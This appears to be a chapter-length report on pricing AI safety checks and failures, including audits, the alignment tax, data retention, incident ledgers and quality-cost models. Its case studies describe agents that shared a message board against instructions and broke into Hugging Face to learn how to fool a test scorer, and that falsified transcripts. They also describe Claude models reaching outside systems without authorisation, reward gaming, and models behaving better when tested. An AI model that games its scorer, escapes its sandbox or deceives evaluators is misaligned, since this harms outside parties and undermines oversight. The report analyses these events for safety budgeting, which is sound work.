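Safety audits are larger. In Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour, other AI models ran around 4,150 investigations of each model tested. If the investigator and the tested model together read 2 million tokens and wrote 100,000 in each investigation, then at Fable 5.2's list prices an investigation would cost $20 and the audit $83,000. Auditing five releases a year would cost about $415,000. The token counts are guesses, and the cost is proportional to them.

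Staff time adds to the computing cost. The Anthropic assessment that included this audit also took "many person-days of expert time", and experts read hundreds of transcripts by hand. Fifty person-days at $1,500 each would add $75,000 per release, nearly as much as the computing.

Tests need upkeep as well. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic discovered that some of its computer-use training environments were rewarding the model for guessing passwords. Staff had checked the older environments with earlier, less capable models and had not rechecked them after improving the process. They then audited every one, found that about half either encouraged cheating or left room for it, and temporarily removed those from future training runs. A budget based on checking each environment once would not have covered this work.

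### The alignment tax

The cost of prevention includes the compute and staff time that go into safety training, as well as any capability the model loses because of it. Researchers call this lost capability the alignment tax.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues tested whether steering models towards helpful, honest and harmless answers made them worse at other tasks. They steered models of several sizes, mainly with a long prompt of example conversations. Small models lost some ability on other tasks, but large ones did not. Those models are now very old, and the question came up again with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

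Huang, Hu and colleagues, in *Safety Tax* (2025), gave safety training to models that had already learned to reason. The models became safer, but their reasoning got worse. Two other studies from the same year found much less harm to reasoning. In *STAR-1* (2025), Wang, Tu and colleagues trained on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples and reported an average safety gain of 40% and an average reasoning loss of 1.1%. Xue and Mirzasoleiman, in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), confined the safety training to a small set of added parameters and found that it left reasoning intact. All three studies used open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so their percentages don't transfer to a product like Fable. They do suggest that the loss in reasoning depends heavily on how the developer does the training, so developers should not budget for a fixed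 loss.

Measuring the tax from safety training requires two versions of a model that differ only in that training. Fable and Mythos don't meet this requirement because they are the same trained model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The classifiers cause this five-point gap, so it belongs under appraisal. Anthropic gives standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points for these scores, which makes the gap about twice its own standard error, and a test of that size could not reliably detect a one-point loss.

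A developer can price the tax by estimating how much more it must spend to get the same work done. If safety training made the invented assistant need 2% more computing per job, the tax would be $2,000 a day, twice the cost of its first classifier. The tax can also be negative. For example, a coding agent that learns to ask before deleting files may waste less effort on work its user didn't want.

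### Storing data so that someone can check it

With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic introduced a rule to keep all prompts and answers for 30 days. Some misuse is visible only across many sessions and accounts, so a monitor that checks each request in isolation will miss it. The company also expected the stored data to help it reduce false alarms. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that the rule affected organisations with zero-data-retention arrangements, whose prompts and answers the company had not been keeping. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their data.

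Storing traffic is much cheaper than checking it again. If each of the assistant's requests takes up 20 kilobytes, 30 days of traffic comes to 6,000 gigabytes, which costs $5 a day to store at an assumed $0.025 per gigabyte per month. Running the first classifier again on a single day's traffic costs another $1,000.

The largest costs fell on customers, especially in regulated industries. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a business that lets another company hold its sensitive data has to notify its own customers, change contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Some businesses stayed away. The Stack wrote of enterprise customers "put off" by the policy, and Mowshowitz listed Fable's data retention among the reasons for Anthropic's slower third quarter. Nobody has separated its effect from the other reasons, such as stronger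 competition, so there is no published figure for the lost sales. For the invented assistant, losing 1% of requests at a profit of half a cent each would cost $500 a day, a hundred times the cost of storage.

In September, after working with more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems still analyse it, but the warnings go to the customer, whose staff decide which ones are real. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack.

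The new system was not ready when Anthropic announced it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that eligible customers may meanwhile use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. Classifiers still screen these customers' requests as they arrive, but without stored records, Anthropic cannot look for patterns across sessions. It gave up that part of the check for a time to keep these customers. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

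Anthropic doesn't charge for the safeguards. The customer's cloud provider charges for storing, reading and writing the data and for moving it out, and the customer pays the people who review the warnings. If the invented assistant's developer made the same arrangement with all its customers, its appraisal bill would fall from $10,500 a day to $2,500. The other $8,000 would still be part of the cost of checking, but banks, hospitals and law firms would pay it in wages.

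## Measuring what failures cost

Failure costs are harder to add up than checking costs because they are scattered. A single failure can show up as overtime in one department, a refund in another and, often, a loss in the books of somebody the developer has never dealt with. A failure account lists these costs together and links each one to the incident that caused it.

### Building the account

The account starts with a list of incidents, including near misses, since the same fault may do damage next time. For each incident, the company records when the failure began, who noticed it and when, and whether it harmed anyone outside the company.

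The company's direct costs come next: staff time, refunds, legal fees and the profit lost to delayed releases. Suppose the coding agent from the earlier examples wipes a shop's order records. The developer has twelve employees spend three days each on the incident at $800 a day, refunds $1,200, and pays a lawyer $5,000, for a total of $35,000. The shop loses $60,000 in profit, and its customers spend time worth $5,000 chasing their orders. The incident costs $100,000 in all, about a third of which appears in the developer's books.

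If the developer then pays the shop $40,000 in compensation, its private cost rises to $75,000, but the social cost is still $100,000, because the payment only moves a loss from one company to the other. Adding the compensation to the shop's full loss would count the $40,000 twice. A fine is also a transfer, from the company to the government. Legal work is a real cost to society because it uses up lawyers' time.

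Many entries will have no figure at first. It helps to mark every entry as known (someone has published the figure), estimable (someone has the records to calculate it) or unknown. Unknown entries should stay in the account without a figure, because readers will read a missing entry as zero.

People responding to a failure that harmed outsiders often find other faults that haven't yet harmed anyone. The cost of fixing those faults is internal, and the cost of the rest of the response is external.

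### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing its agents' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, were sharing a message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

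The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer asking about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. If OpenAI had closed its account of failure costs on 15 July, it would have missed the attack.

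The public record supports a ledger like this:

| Entry | Who bears it | Category | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's emergency response and repairs | Hugging Face | External | Estimable |
| Replacing access tokens, checking accounts | Hugging Face's users | External | Estimable |
| Misuse of data or credentials the agents reached | Hugging Face, perhaps its customers | External | Unknown |
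| Computing for METR's investigation | OpenAI | External | Known: about $400,000 |
| METR's staff time | METR | External | Estimable |
| OpenAI's own investigation | OpenAI | External | Estimable |
| Legal work on state inquiries and California's suit | OpenAI, taxpayers | External | Estimable |
| Penalties and court-ordered changes | OpenAI | External | Unknown |
| Extra security that other organisations buy | Everyone else online | External | Unknown |
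| Agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI | Internal | Estimable |
| Paused model work | OpenAI | Internal | Estimable |

Only one line item has a published amount. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, and METR estimated that it used about $400,000 in credits. Running the models presumably cost OpenAI less. Three investigators also spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and writing up the findings took more time.

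The victim's costs are almost certainly larger. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and had staff working around the clock. Hugging Face could calculate these costs from its payroll and invoices. It also advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity. If 100,000 users had each spent 15 minutes on that, at $40 an hour, it would have cost $1 million that would not appear in any company's accounts.

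Hugging Face, the victim, also lost time because of other developers' safety checks. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It then switched to an open-weight model, which it could download and run on its own machines. Under the rule for false alarms, the lost time is an appraisal cost of the companies whose classifiers blocked the requests, even though Hugging Face bore it while responding to the attack.

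The data entry may never be known. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* traces how the public account changed during July as evidence came in, and points out that finding no bulk extraction in the logs under review does not prove that no data left. The investigators' evidence also had gaps. METR's datasets missed a small part of the agents' communication, and agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents it called "often-unreliable".

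The legal costs will take longest to settle. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI in August, after several states had jointly written to the company. California sued on 16 November, and Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state's attorney general considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from a developer's unsafe experiments. They do bear that cost, but nobody can say how much of the world's security spending this one incident caused.

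The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other outside systems, including foreign government databases of health information, and that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Each of these needs its own row in OpenAI's failure account. METR's investigation can't be used to fill them in, because its scope ended on 13 July and excluded both the earlier training incidents and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

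### What repairs consist of

Anthropic has described its corrective work in more detail than most companies, though it has given no cost figures. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate its own evaluations, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Internet access had been left open by mistake in an outside evaluator's test environment.

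Anthropic then stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. During the pause, it built a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also searched the records of recent internal evaluations for earlier escapes and found badly configured environments that models had exploited, though none of these cases had compromised an outside system. Staff moved the riskiest tests to more strongly isolated environments and used models to look for weaknesses in the isolation. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that OpenAI had also paused some model work over safety concerns.

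Some of the cost moved to other organisations. Anthropic asked every partner that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify its test environment before each evaluation, let the model try to break out under supervision, confirm that the tasks are solvable, and monitor the runs as they happen. An evaluator that does all this will spend more on each test, but Anthropic's failure account won't include the increase unless the evaluator raises its fee.

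The same post describes larger efforts from earlier in the year, which don't belong in the cost of the July incidents. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training after a model began to game its rewards, which was an internal failure cost. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, rebuilt the system behind them and flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, in many cases until early summer. If each engineer cost $25,000 a month and the reassignment lasted two months, it cost $7.5 million, plus the profit lost by delaying features. The company began the security drive because it expected attacks, so most of that sum is a prevention cost. Adding it to the cost of the incidents would make the failures look several times more expensive than they were.

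Repairs also continue after the first month. Anthropic later wrote about the incidents that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage bad behaviour. A failure account should therefore stay open, with a date for the next review.

### Character.AI

Character.AI runs chatbots that play characters, and many users treated them as friends, therapists or romantic partners. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a romantic relationship with one of the chatbots. Families sued, alleging that the platform had pushed teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. The company settled several of these suits in 2026 and filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational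 headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026).

| Entry | Who bears it | Category | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and self-harm, as families allege | Users and families | External | Unknown |
| Settlements | Character.AI | External | Estimable |
| Lawyers and dealings with regulators | Character.AI | External | Estimable |
| States' investigations and court work | Taxpayers | External | Estimable |
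| Loss of privacy if private chats change hands | Users | External | Unknown |
| Failures the company caught in time | Character.AI | Internal | Unknown |
| Running losses | Investors and creditors | Mostly not a failure cost | Known: $8–9 million a month in August |

One simple way to price this failure is by the company's loss of value. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) gives the winning bid for the platform as more than $32 million, and Disney is to pay another $20 million for a licence and some of the company's legal claims. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the platform bid at $24.7 million. Both sales await a court hearing on 7 and 8 December. Subtracting the $32 million and the $20 million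 from the 2023 valuation gives a loss of nearly $950 million.

Most of that has little to do with safety. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that Character.AI said legal costs contributed to its bankruptcy but that the business was unsustainable even without them. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports more than $50 million in debt, which the company blamed on high development costs.

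The published figures allow a rough upper limit on the legal costs. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) takes them from Koebler's reporting on the chief executive's declaration. From January to August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so even in its best month the company would have been $4.2 million short before legal costs. If August's spending was typical, a loss of $9 million leaves at most $4.8 million a month for everything else, including rent, advertising and legal work. Revenue was probably below its peak, which would lower that limit. The calculation excludes settlements the company had agreed to but not yet paid.

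The sale could cause further harm. Forty-two state attorneys general tried to block it over children's privacy, saying the data covers more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Under the terms of the sale, the buyer won't receive under-18s' accounts or data. Other users' chats will transfer with the platform, and any harm to those users will depend on what later owners do.

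The first line of the ledger matters most and is the hardest to fill in. US agencies that weigh safety rules commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. That figure is based on small reductions in risk across many people and doesn't measure a family's loss, but using it keeps a death from being counted as zero in a budget. Causation is also hard to establish. A settlement ends a lawsuit without deciding what the chatbot contributed, and nobody knows how many other users came to harm without their families suing. Settlement sums are therefore a poor measure of the harm, since they show only what the company paid to the people who sued.

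### Why incident counts mislead

With two cases this hard to price, it is tempting to count incidents instead. The number of recorded incidents is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = number of uses × failures per use × share of failures recorded

The number of recorded incidents depends on how much AI is used, how often it fails, and what share of failures editors record, all of which change from year to year. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. If use tripled over the same period and the share recorded stayed the same, failures per use fell by almost half, but if that share also halved, failures per use hardly changed.

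The share of incidents recorded depends on how they are collected. Human editors review each submission to the database, and its coverage leans towards English-language media and conspicuous cases. An automated monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collects reports in many languages and counted 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the database recorded in all of 2025.

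News can also change how many failures people report. it-daily's *Models not fully aligned* cites a Guardian report that the number of documented cases of AI systems slipping out of their users' control nearly doubled in July 2026, to more than 300. The Hugging Face disclosures came that same month. More systems may have misbehaved, but people were also more likely to look for such cases and report them.

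The number of recorded incidents is even more misleading as a denominator. Dividing total losses by it overstates the cost per failure, because large failures are the ones people hear about. Dividing the failures a monitor caught by that number overstates the detection rate (the share of real failures that a check catches), because it omits the failures nobody caught.

A developer with two independent sources of failure reports can estimate how many failures both missed. Suppose a monitor finds 60 failures in a month, users report 40, and 12 appear on both lists. The developer then knows of 88 different failures. The monitor caught 12 of the 40 that users reported, or 30%. If it also caught 30% of all failures, there were 200 in total, and both sources missed 112. Counting only the known failures would put the monitor's detection rate at 68% (60 of 88). Ecologists use the same method to estimate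 fish populations. The estimate is too low if both sources tend to catch the same obvious failures.

Old records, if someone kept them, are another source of evidence. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run classifiers over training data to find out how often similar incidents happened earlier. Anthropic did a version of this when it searched its evaluation records.

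### When an audit finds nothing

The most direct way to look for unnoticed failures is to review a random sample of the activity that the monitors passed. Reviewers usually find no serious failures in the sample, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding no failures in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if there are no failures in n randomly audited cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. An audit of 3,000 cases with no failures is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 1,000.

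To bound the rate at 1 in 100,000, a developer therefore has to review about 300,000 cases without finding a failure. At $4 a review, that costs $1.2 million. For the invented assistant with 10 million requests a day, that bound would allow up to 100 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million reviews and cost $120 million.

The 300,000 reviews would also occupy the assistant's 21 reviewers for 150 days, since together they handle 2,000 cases a day. A developer that releases five models a year replaces each one after about 73 days, before the audit is half finished.

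The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they see. If they miss half, the bound doubles to 6/n, and the same assurance costs $2.4 million. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed real problems in training environments as false positives. A company can measure how often reviewers miss failures by slipping known ones into the sample. If reviewers catch 160 of 200, the bound becomes 3/n divided by 0.8, or 3.75/n.

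Using an AI reviewer costs much less. The assistant's second classifier costs $0.003 a check, so 300,000 checks would cost $900. But if that classifier already screens live traffic, it will tend to miss the same failures again. The bound covers only the kinds of failure the reviewer can recognise, so an AI reviewer needs the same test with known failures, including some that the live monitor missed.

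The sample has to be random too. Reviewing the most suspicious traffic first finds more failures per dollar, but it can't show how high the failure rate could be in traffic that nobody examined. Even a random sample can miss failures that come in bursts. If a criminal group sends thousands of harmful requests over one weekend, a sample from the following month won't include any of them.

An audit that finds one failure is still useful. With one failure in n cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, so 300,000 reviews would give a bound of about 1 in 63,000. The company can also study the failure.

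### Rare, large losses

Even an accurate failure rate is a poor guide to cost when some failures are far more expensive than others. Suppose a developer has 1,000 small failures a year at $2,000 each, for a total of $2 million, and also runs a 1% risk each year of a disaster that would cost $1 billion. The risk of disaster adds $10 million a year to the expected cost and makes up five sixths of it, but in 99 years out of 100 the failure account will show only the $2 million.

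The chance of ten years in a row without a disaster is about 90%. A manager who averages those ten years will conclude that failures cost $2 million a year, a sixth of the true expected cost. If the disaster happens in the tenth year, the average jumps to about $102 million, which is far too high. Ten years is too short to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-hundred-year event. By the 3/n rule, bounding the annual risk at 1% would take about 300 disaster-free years. No AI developer has such a record, and the models would have changed hundreds of times over that period. Insurers pricing cover for these losses have the same problem.

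The alternative is to break the disaster into steps and use near misses to estimate the early ones. Suppose a developer loses control of agents 80 times a year in testing, one in 20 of those incidents reaches an outside system, and one in 400 of those intrusions causes a billion-dollar loss. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance of such a loss each year. The first number can come from incident logs and the second from investigations like METR's, but the third is mostly judgement. The expected loss from disasters is $10 million a year if the third figure is one in 400, $1 million if it is one in 4,000, and about $100 million if it is one in 40.

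Near misses should therefore have a row in the account even when they cost nothing. A developer that records only harmful incidents has no data for the first step, and it won't notice if escapes rise from 80 to 160 a year.

A budget should list the cost of ordinary failures separately from the cost of possible disasters. The first can be an average from the company's records. The second should be a range, such as $1 million to $100 million a year, with the assumptions beside it. This range should cover everyone's losses, including any that the company could not afford to pay.

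## Choosing how much checking to pay for

A company that has measured what its checks and failures cost can ask whether spending another dollar on checking would save more than a dollar in failures. Quality engineers have long disagreed about when to stop, with some expecting every company to reach a point where it should accept the remaining defects and others thinking it should keep going until there are none.

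### The cost curve and its critics

In the classic Lundvall-Juran model, total quality cost follows a U-shaped curve as quality improves. The first improvements are cheap and save a lot. Later ones cost more and save less, until the next improvement would cost more than the failures it removes. Total quality cost is lowest at that point, even though some defects remain.

Suppose the brake-hose maker produces 10,000 defective hoses a year, which cost it $100 each on average. The table shows the total annual cost, in thousands of dollars, if each halving of that number adds $100,000 a year to prevention and appraisal costs, and if it adds $25,000.

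| Defective hoses | Failure cost | Total at $100,000 per halving | Total at $25,000 per halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 600 | 525 |
| 2,500 | 250 | 450 | 300 |
| 1,250 | 125 | **425** | 200 |
| 625 | 63 | 463 | 163 |
| 313 | 31 | 531 | **156** |
| 156 | 16 | 616 | 166 |

At the higher price, the company should stop at 1,250 defects, because the next halving would save $62,500 and cost $100,000. At the lower price, it should continue to about 313.

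Philip Crosby and the American statistician W. Edwards Deming both rejected the idea of an acceptable number of defects. Foster (1996), in *An examination of the relationship between conformance and quality-related costs*, notes that various authors had criticised the Lundvall-Juran model for accepting imperfect quality. Arthur Schneiderman argued in 1986 that the model's cost curve turns upwards before zero defects because its creators assumed that the cost of perfection is infinite. If preventing the last defect costs less than leaving it in, the cheapest number of defects is zero. Plunkett and Dale reviewed the published models in 1988, judged many of them inaccurate and misleading, and doubted that the minimum exists.

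Data from factories fit the fixed curve poorly. Ittner (1996), in *Exploratory Evidence on the Behavior of Quality Costs*, followed the quality costs that 49 manufacturing units of 21 companies reported over time. On a fixed curve, a company can reduce failures only by spending more on prevention and appraisal. Most of the units kept reducing their failure costs while holding that spending steady or cutting it. Ittner attributes this to learning, which moves the whole curve down at companies with an effective quality programme. But the minimum of a lower curve can still be at a defect rate above zero, as the last column of the table shows. The study is evidence against settling permanently on one defect rate, but it doesn't establish whether zero is the right target.

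Plewa, Kaiser and Hartmann, in *Long-run quality performance dynamics and quality cost changes*, found the same pattern in reports from 204 plants in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, each comparing one year with three years earlier. Total quality cost fell by 0.4 percentage points, to 2.6% of sales, mostly because failure costs fell. Plants that saved more on failures also tended to save more on prevention and appraisal. The plants volunteered for the survey, and the results are correlations.

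These figures are also shares of sales, which had grown by 46% on average. The regressions imply that spending on prevention and appraisal, in euros, rose by about 42%, so the study doesn't justify a smaller checking budget.

Learning also changes the best quality level. In Fine's 1986 model, from *Quality Improvement and Learning in Productive Systems*, that level keeps rising if experience makes quality control cheaper. If experience instead lowers the direct cost of manufacturing, the level falls over time but stays above what it would be without learning. Ittner, Nagar and Rajan found in 2001 that some kinds of prevention brought larger returns than others, and that past spending on failures helped companies handle later failures more cheaply.

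An AI developer can't assume its costs will fall as these factories' did. A hose maker can refine one process for years, while a developer may replace its model every ten weeks and faces people looking for gaps. Schiffauerova and Thomson concluded from their survey that a company should choose the quality-cost model that suits its situation. For a developer, that means recalculating the best level of checking with each major release.

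### The break-even failure rate

Few companies can draw their own curve, because they don't know what each further improvement would cost. Deming's *Out of the Crisis* (1986) gives an inspection rule that needs less information. If a check costs c, a share p of items is bad and each bad item that gets through causes a loss L, then leaving an item unchecked costs p × L on average. A company should therefore check every item if p × L is greater than c, and none if it is smaller.

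That version assumes that checks catch everything. With a detection rate d, and a share s of requests checked, the average cost is:

cost per request = s × c + p × L × (1 − s × d) = p × L + s × (c − p × d × L)

The cost is linear in s, so the cheapest choice is to check everything or nothing. Checking everything is cheaper when p × d × L is greater than c, so the break-even failure rate p is c ÷ (d × L).

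The invented assistant's checks cost $0.00105 per request, which is its daily checking bill divided by 10 million requests. If each failure costs everyone affected a total of $500 and the checks catch 60% of failures, the break-even rate is 0.00105 ÷ (0.6 × 500), or 3.5 failures per million requests. Halving the false alarms would cut the cost to $0.00067 per request and the break-even rate to 2.2 per million, so the developer should then also check traffic with failure rates between 2.2 and 3.5 per million.

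The all-or-nothing result holds only for requests with the same failure rate. Suppose the assistant averages 3 failures per million requests, which is too few to justify checking everything. Suppose also that it fails 21 times per million on a tenth of its traffic, perhaps questions about chemistry and hacking, and once per million on the rest. The developer should then check that tenth, which costs $1,050 a day and avoids $6,300 in losses.

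The developer should also apply the rule to each stage separately, because a budget with only one total for checking won't show whether each stage is worth its cost. Suppose the two classifiers alone would catch 50% of failures, and human reviewers raise that to 60%. At 10 failures per million, or 100 a day, the classifiers cost $2,500 a day and avoid $25,000 in losses. The reviewers cost $8,000 and avoid another $5,000. They also clear false alarms, but on the earlier estimate those cost only $760 a day in lost customers. The whole system is well worth its cost, but the reviewers cost more than they save, at least until the failure rate reaches about 16 per million or reviewing gets cheaper.

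### When the company bears a tenth of the loss

The $500 is a social cost. If the company bears only $50 of it, the company's own break-even rate is ten times higher, at 35 failures per million. At 10 per million, the daily figures are:

| | Everyone, including the company | The company alone |
|---|---|---|
| Losses avoided | $30,000 | $3,000 |
| Cost of checks | $10,500 | $10,500 |
| Net result | $19,500 gain | $7,500 loss |

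If a company considers only its own finances, it will skip these checks, and society as a whole will lose about $7 million a year. At this failure rate, the company would break even on the checks if it bore $175 of each loss.

Above 35 failures per million, the company has its own financial reason to check, and below 3.5 the checks cost more than they save anyone. Between those rates, the public still has a financial reason to want the checks but the company doesn't. Better safety training can create this conflict. A developer that reduces its failures from 50 per million to 10 makes the assistant much safer but loses its own financial reason to keep checking.

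### What the rule leaves out

Applying the rule requires an estimate of the failure rate, and nobody has a good one for rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that the assistant's failure rate is below 3.5 per million, its developer would have to review about 860,000 random requests and find no failures (by the 3/n rule). At $4 per request, the review would cost $3.4 million, nearly as much as running all the checks for a year.

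A developer can still decide sensibly without that proof by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. If the true rate is 1 per million, the checks waste $7,500 a day. If it is 30 per million, skipping them costs society $79,500 a day. If those are the only two possibilities, checking is worthwhile if the higher rate has at least a 9% chance of being right. The developer should also keep checking a small random sample even when the rule favours checking nothing, because otherwise it won't notice if the rate rises.

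Different checks can also miss the same failures for the same reason. Suppose the assistant's developer adds a second set of checks that also catches 60% of failures. If the two sets miss failures independently, together they catch 84%. At 10 failures per million, that is 24 more caught each day, worth $12,000. If both sets were trained on the same examples and miss the same failures, the second adds nothing. Combining separately measured detection rates as if the misses were independent can therefore badly overstate what a safety budget buys.

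In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects failures to interact in ways nobody foresees. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex systems with tightly linked parts and little slack will have accidents whatever safety devices they have. Companies are now adding AI agents to such systems. Average failure rates predict these accidents poorly, and engineers in older industries supplement them with other methods. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by a former risk assessor at ExxonMobil, lists investigating near misses and analyzing how equipment fails, along with statistics, among the methods of reliability engineering.

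The rule also depends on items behaving the same whether or not anyone is testing them. A brake hose does, but an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it does in use. If the failure rate is 2 per million in tests but 10 per million in use, a developer that trusts the tests will drop checks that are worth $19,500 a day to society. More tests of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in the wrong number. It needs to estimate the rate from live use, for example by comparing what monitors catch with what users report.

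People who misuse the system adapt too. A fraudster who learns that nobody is checking will attempt fraud more often, so removing a check can raise the failure rate. The rule should use the failure rate the system would have without the check, but a developer that already runs the check can observe only the rate with it.

### Prevention or inspection

Deming told managers to "cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality", and *You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, applies his advice to AI. It argues that red-teaming, evaluation suites and output classifiers all look for failures that the model has already learned to produce. A new model can reach hundreds of millions of users within months, and their requests go far beyond any test set. Inspectors also can't see most of what happens inside the model. The post calls for methods that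 change the model's internal workings so that the failures don't arise.

Part of this argument depends on how the post classifies safety work. It describes current practice as "overwhelmingly an inspection regime", but it counts training from human feedback as inspection because that training responds to behaviour the model has already produced. In quality-cost accounts, such training is prevention because it changes the system. The post has no spending figures to show which category gets more money. Its author also has an interest in the answer because they lead a team developing a method of the kind the post recommends. The post reports no results for that method.

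The computing needed for each automated check can fall much faster than use grows. Anthropic, for example, reduced the extra computing for its weapons classifiers from 23.7% to about 1%. The post's claim that inspection never keeps up with growing use is therefore too strong, though it is more plausible for human review, which takes more people as the number of flagged cases rises.

A reader, Remy Wehrung, replied under the post that mature high-risk industries combine safe design with monitoring during operation and later oversight. The post uses aviation as a warning because of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, yet careful design, redundancy and certification have also made aircraft extremely safe. Wehrung accepted that inspection alone is not enough, but said that nobody can assume a system is safe because of its architecture either. This is the main reason to keep paying for measurement. A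 developer that believes new training has cut failures from 10 per million to 3 can confirm this only by checking. If it cancels checks because of that belief and is wrong, it will lose checks that were still worth their cost.

Spending on prevention and spending on appraisal also affect each other's value. Suppose new safety training would halve the assistant's failure rate from 10 to 5 per million. Without checks, that is worth $25,000 a day to society. With checks that already catch 60% of failures, it is worth $10,000, because the checks would have caught most of the failures it prevents. The training also makes the checks less valuable, since at 5 failures per million they save only $4,500 a day more than they cost. A developer that evaluates prevention and appraisal each as if the other didn't exist will count some avoided failures twice. It should instead compare combinations of the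 two, each with enough random checking to show whether the prevention works.

### Losses too large to average

Rare disasters don't average out over a year as $500 losses do. A company's own calculation also leaves out any loss beyond what it could pay, so a company worth $2 billion would count a $50 billion disaster as a $2 billion loss.

Society can still price such risks before anything happens. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers would still have to guess the probabilities, but they would have to write down their guesses, which others could then challenge.

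In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) bases the value of reducing extinction risk on what people pay to avoid dying. He uses the US government's figure of about $10 million per life, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person. That is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He accepts that the comparison is loose and that the 4% may not have been the right amount.

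In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk that arrives at the end of a period. At the best level of spending:

share of income spent on safety ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and a value of $10 million is about 180 years. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

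The full calculation uses more detailed assumptions. Without any spending, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Money can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Future generations count for nothing. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

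| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% without spending | 8.3% |
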